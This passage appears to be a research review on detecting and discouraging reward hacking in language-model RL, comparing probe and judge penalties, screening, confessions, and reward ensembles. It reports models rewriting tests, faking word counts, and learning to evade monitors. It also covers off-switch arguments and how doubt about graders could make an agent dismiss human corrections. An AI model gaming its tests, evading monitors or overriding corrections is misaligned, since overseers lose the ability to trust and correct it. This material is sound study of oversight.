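To use the reading in training, Wu and Tang calculate z, the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's shortcut score exceeds its group's average. They adjust the reward before GRPO computes the advantages, and only for attempts with a positive z:

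- Additive penalty: new reward = r − αz
- Multiplicative penalty: new reward = r × (1 − α / (1 + e^(−z)))

Suppose one of five attempts at a problem rewrites the test, and its shortcut score is well above the other four scores, which are equal. Its z is then 2. With the multiplicative penalty and α = 2, as in the main experiments, the advantages change as follows.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | New reward | New advantage |
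|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 3.5 | +0.81 | 3.5 | +1.09 |
| Correct program | 3.5 | +0.81 | 3.5 | +1.09 |
| Rewritten test | 3.5 | +0.81 | −2.67 | −1.56 |
| Wrong program | 0.5 | −1.06 | 0.5 | −0.20 |
| Program that doesn't compile | 0 | −1.38 | 0 | −0.41 |

At α = 2, the penalty makes the reward negative for any attempt with an above-average shortcut score, although Wu and Tang describe it as a discount. The negative reward matters once hacking is common, because z shrinks as more of the group hacks. The next table shows what a successful hack would earn if all the hacks in a group had the same shortcut score and all the other attempts shared a lower one.

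| Share of the group that hacks | Additive, α = 2 | Multiplicative, α = 1 | Multiplicative, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.5 | 0.42 | −2.67 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| 90% | 2.83 | 1.46 | −0.58 |

A wrong program that compiles earns 0.5. Once half the group hacks, hacking earns less than failing honestly only in the last column. This fits the results for Phi, which hacked 84.0% of the time with the multiplicative penalty at α = 1, 64.8% with the additive penalty at α = 2, and 24.9% with the multiplicative penalty at α = 2.

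Without any penalty, Phi hacked 99.9% of the time and solved only 1.2% of the test problems when it could not tamper with the tests. The best penalty raised its solve rate to 12.0%, compared with 15.2% for a model trained without the loophole. Llama's hacking fell from 78.9% to 15.1%. A penalty based on a language-model judge reduced hacking nearly as much, to 31.6% for Phi and 23.6% for Llama, so using the activations gave only a modest advantage.

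It is unclear where Wu and Tang read the shortcut score. They write that they read it at the last token of the prompt, but all attempts at the same problem share that token, so they would all have the same score and none would receive a penalty. Presumably the score comes from the attempt itself.

### Penalties, screening and the choice of monitor

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, used the same loophole to compare two responses to a flagged attempt. A *penalty* lowers the attempt's reward, and *screening* leaves the attempt out of the training update. They trained Qwen3-4B ten times in each condition.

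In an earlier version of the benchmark, the December 2025 post *Steering RL Training*, penalties had worked better than screening. When the monitor had the correct labels for which attempts were hacks, both methods kept hacking below 1%. With a probe, the penalty prevented hacking in all three runs, while one of the three screened runs learned to hack. With a language-model judge, two of the three screened runs learned to hack. Screening removed the successful hacks but did not discourage related behaviour. Correct programs that also overwrote the test function stayed in the training data, and overwriting became more common.

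The larger study was less encouraging, because in most runs with a probe or judge penalty the model still learned to hack. Its probe was trained on data about other situations, whereas the earlier probe was trained on examples of the hack itself. The penalty worked again when Wong and colleagues trained a probe on hacks from three previous runs, but a developer can't do this before knowing what the hack will look like.

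The pattern of a monitor's mistakes mattered as much as their number. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and erred at random. These did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy, because the model could not learn to trigger a random error. With a real judge, the model learned to add a block of explanation after its hacks, which it did for 29% of them, compared with 5% without the judge.

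Whether hacking pays also depends on how often honest work succeeds. The penalty is 3 points, so a hack earns 0.5 if the monitor catches it and 3.5 if it doesn't. Against a monitor with 90% accuracy, the expected rewards are:

- Hacking: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8
- Honest attempt, 35% chance of success: 0.35 × 3.5 + 0.65 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The last term is the cost of false alarms. If the model can solve only 20% of problems, an honest attempt is also worth 0.8, and the penalty no longer gives it a reason to avoid hacking. Even without a monitor, all runs hacked on the hardest set of problems, compared with 60% on the easiest. This agrees with Wu and Tang's finding that hacking returns when honest reward is scarce.

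Neither kind of monitor was better on every task. In a medical chat task that rewarded agreement with patients' mistaken diagnoses, improved versions of the probe and the judge each reduced this agreement by about 23 percentage points. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the judge reduced invented facts by 86 points and the probe by only 9, because the probe detected only about 30% of the hacks that emerged.

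Penalizing a signal of doubt would be a mistake. Suppose a model writes a correct sorting function and notices that it fails only because of a typo in the test. The failed test already punishes the model for correct work, and a penalty on doubt would punish it again and teach it to stop noticing such errors. Screening would at least prevent the false score from training the model.

### Keeping the signal readable

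Training against a probe can make the probe less reliable, because the activations change along with the behaviour. How quickly this happens depends partly on how the training uses the probe's output.

A probe's reading can change a model in two ways. If the training program only subtracts the reading from the reward, the model learns to produce attempts that get lower readings. If the program also sends gradients through the probe, it adjusts the weights to lower the reading for the same text. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) compares the two on a number puzzle in which a forbidden file contained the answer. Within ten updates of ordinary GRPO, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of attempts to opening it in all of them. With either use of the probe, the model almost never opened the file, and it solved at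 least 96% of the puzzles honestly.

The probe's balanced accuracy, for which guessing gives 0.5, started at 0.98. It fell to 0.57 when gradients passed through the probe, but fell only to 0.87–0.90 when the probe's reading affected just the reward. A newly fitted linear probe reached at least 0.97 in every case, so the information was still in the activations.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu found the same contrast over 720 training steps, twice as long as the run in which their model had learned to hack. When they kept their monitor unchanged and used it to lower rewards, hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, and the monitor could still detect nearly all of a set of known hacks. When they sent gradients through the monitor, it no longer detected those hacks by the end of training. A linear probe suppressed hacking just as well but was less accurate at detecting it afterwards.

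Keeping gradients out of the probe does not fully solve the problem. Wong and colleagues found that activations shifted in ways that evaded their probe even when the probe affected only the reward. Screening prevented this shift, but in some runs the model still learned hacks that the probe had missed from the start.

Refitting a probe for doubt would be harder than refitting one for hacks, because researchers would need new cases where they know both that the grader is wrong and that the model has noticed. A fixed set of tasks built on the four-cell design could provide these cases throughout training, as long as the model never trains on those tasks.

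### Rewarding the model for reporting a problem

A model could also learn to express its doubt in words. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI method that trains a model to follow its answer with a *confession*. The confession lists what the answer should have achieved, whether it did, and any uncertainties or conflicts. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the answer. A model that has gamed a test can therefore keep its reward and earn more by admitting what it did. If it lost that reward by admitting it, it would often earn more by staying silent.

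A model can also fool the judge of its confession, but Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be the easier way to earn the reward. If a false confession succeeds half the time, an honest one earns more reward on average as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. The judge should often accept honest confessions at that rate after a deliberate hack, because the model can point to exactly what it did.

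A test of this used a judge that was bad at counting words. The task was to write a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words, and the model learned to put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence whatever its real length. During training, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the answers. The accuracy of the confessions eventually rose to nearly 100%, even though the same judge was scoring them.

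In an honest confession, the model states that its work fails the task, but it need not state that the grader will accept the work, and doubt about the reward requires both. Barak and colleagues found that confessions were more likely to fail when the model was genuinely confused, and a confused model would not doubt a false reward either. They tested whether the model admitted misbehaviour, so their results do not show whether it would report a grader that rejects good work.

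Agents often notice problems they could report. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In 404 of 681 runs that involved hacking, the agent wrote that it had found the shortcut or questioned whether the method was valid. In 291 of those 404, it presented the shortcut as a successful strategy, so training would mainly have to change what agents do with what they notice.

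The essay *Reporting Tasks as Reward-Hackable* proposes letting a model report a flawed test during training and giving it perhaps 110% of the normal reward if the report is correct. This appears to be untested. The obvious risk is that the model learns to report every test. If it can solve a problem 35% of the time, a false report earns more reward on average than an honest attempt when the checker accepts more than 32% of false reports (0.35 / 1.1). If it can solve the problem only 5% of the time, that threshold falls to 4.5%. False reports would therefore have the largest advantage on hard problems, where developers also most need to know whether the test is sound.

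One commenter on a similar idea, *rlvr that rewards red teaming the training environment*, objected that it moves reward hacking up a level. The discussion also included a suggestion to reward only reports that simple software can verify, such as proof that the model can open a file it should not have access to.

Some tests can also be proved faulty. Biyani and Dvijotham's SpecGuard system translates a task description and its tests into formal statements and tries to prove that no program could satisfy both. A small, trusted program then checks the proof. If the translation is faithful, this could confirm a report that the sorting test with the typo is faulty. It could not confirm the same about the original test, because a correct sorting function satisfies both that test and the description.

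Trainers could do without a checker if they planted the faults themselves. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 alter the tests for ImpossibleBench, so they knew which tests were wrong. A training set would also need sound tests, and its faulty tests would need to include some that accept bad work and some that reject good work. Otherwise, the model could learn to recognize artificial edits or to complain whenever it fails.

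### Strengthening the signal itself

The closest work to training doubt trains models using other internal signals. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses probes on a model's activations as the reward for open-ended tasks. Computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search. A developer with a working probe for doubt could reward high readings in the same way.

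But rewarding high readings would teach the model to doubt everything. The reward would have to depend on whether the doubt was justified. One standard method is to penalize the squared difference between the model's doubt and the truth, which is 1 if the score is wrong and 0 if it is right. If 20% of scores are wrong, the average penalties are:

| Model's doubt | Average penalty |
|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.80 |
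| Always 0% | 0.20 |
| Always 20% | 0.16 |
| 100% when the score is wrong, 0% when it is right | 0 |

Trainers would need to know R* for these examples, so they would again have to plant the faults. They would then have to test whether the doubt carried over to faults that nobody had planted.

A direction that measures doubt accurately might still be the wrong one to use in training. Fel and colleagues trained an image classifier to identify birds without relying on the background. Accuracy on the hardest group of images was about 90% when they used the difference between two average activations as the background direction, and about 80% when they used the direction from a fitted probe.

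They also distinguish a concept's *expression*, meaning how strongly it appears, from a model's *reliance* on it. For doubt, reliance may be the better target, because some of the models in Nik Khah's button game could identify a lying source but still followed its reports. Expressing more doubt would not help such a model, but training it to use that judgment might.

### Why an uncertain agent might defer

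The main argument for wanting agents to doubt their rewards comes from *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell and co-authors, some of whom also developed inverse reward design. An agent is considering a plan and does not know its true value to people, U. It can act, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide. If the person always decides correctly, the expected values are:

- Act: E[U]
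- Switch off: 0
- Wait: E[max(U, 0)]

Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, because the person allows good plans and stops bad ones. It is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad. An agent that is certain of U gains nothing from waiting.

Suppose a coding agent wants to fix what it believes is a typo in a test. The edit is worth +10 if the agent is right and −10 if it is wrong. The table shows the expected value of each option, including when the person sometimes decides wrongly.

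| Agent's confidence in the edit | Act | Wait, person never errs | Wait, person errs 10% of the time | Wait, person errs 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 75% | 5 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 |

In these cases, the agent should wait only if it thinks the person is more likely to be right than it is. At 75% confidence, it should wait for a person who errs 10% of the time but not for one who errs 30%.

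Ryan Carey objected in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that the result depends on the agent having a good model of the possible rewards. (CIRL, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a framework in which an agent learns from a person what it should value.) If a programming error excludes the true reward from that model, an order to stop may tell the agent nothing. Suppose the error makes the agent 99.9% sure that its edit is good, and it thinks people err 10% of the time. After a person forbids the edit, Bayes' rule gives only a 0.9% probability that it was bad:

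0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.1) = 0.009

The agent would conclude that the person had made a mistake. Carey therefore argued for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly.

### When doubt makes an agent harder to correct

The off-switch argument supports making an agent uncertain about what people want. Doubt about a particular score is different, because an agent can doubt a score while being sure of its own answer. The more confident the agent is in its answer, the more it will doubt a rejection, so an overconfident agent will dismiss the corrections it needs most.

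Training an agent on many faulty tests could teach it that graders in general are unreliable, and it might apply that lesson to the people who correct it, since they are graders too. In the table above, an agent with 75% confidence goes ahead without permission when its estimate of human error rises from 10% to 30%. No experiment seems to have tested whether doubt about software tests spreads to people.

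Training could also make doubt self-serving. Suppose the training program leaves out every attempt whose score the model doubts. Failed attempts normally have a negative advantage, but training would now discourage only the failures whose scores the model accepts. Over time, the model could learn to doubt every low score. Training would also push it to accept high scores, because a success it doubted would not be reinforced.

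To guard against this, developers could include sound corrections that the model is likely to resist, such as a reviewer finding a real error in an answer the model is sure of. The model's doubt should stay low in these cases. Developers could also compare its doubt about acceptances and rejections that are equally likely to be wrong. Existing models may already be biased, since the models in Nik Khah's experiment were much better at recognizing lying sources than honest ones.

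### Putting the uncertainty in the grader

Developers can avoid some of these risks by representing the uncertainty in the grader instead of the agent. A *reward-model ensemble* is a group of separately trained reward models that score the same output. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) tested two cautious ways to combine the scores. One takes the lowest score, and the other averages the scores and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Both reduced overoptimization, in which outputs' scores keep rising while their real quality falls.

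For the sorting task, an ensemble could consist of three tests. If one of them checks the result's type, the always-equal object scores 1, 1 and 0, so the lowest score is 0. If all three use only the same equality check, the object scores 1 on each and the disagreement is zero. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because their members made similar mistakes.

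Taking the lowest score also rejects more good answers than a single grader would. If each of three graders wrongly accepts 20% of bad answers and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones, and their errors are independent, the ensemble accepts only 0.8% of bad answers but rejects 14% of good ones. A correct sort that fails one test because of a typo scores 1, 1 and 0, just like the always-equal object. The lowest score is 0 in both cases, so a person should look at the disagreement before it affects training.

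The same method can combine probes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) trains a model to write practice problems, using a probe's estimate of how useful each problem will be as the reward. It also tries a worst-case reward from several probes. A probe's accuracy and calibration on test data were not enough to show whether it would work as a reward, so a probe for doubt would also need to be tested in training.

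An ensemble gives the agent no reason to distrust corrections, and the agent cannot raise its score by claiming to doubt a result. But the ensemble lacks information that the agent discovers while working, such as a typo that all the graders share. Developers could let the agent report the typo to a person, and change the score only if that person confirms it.
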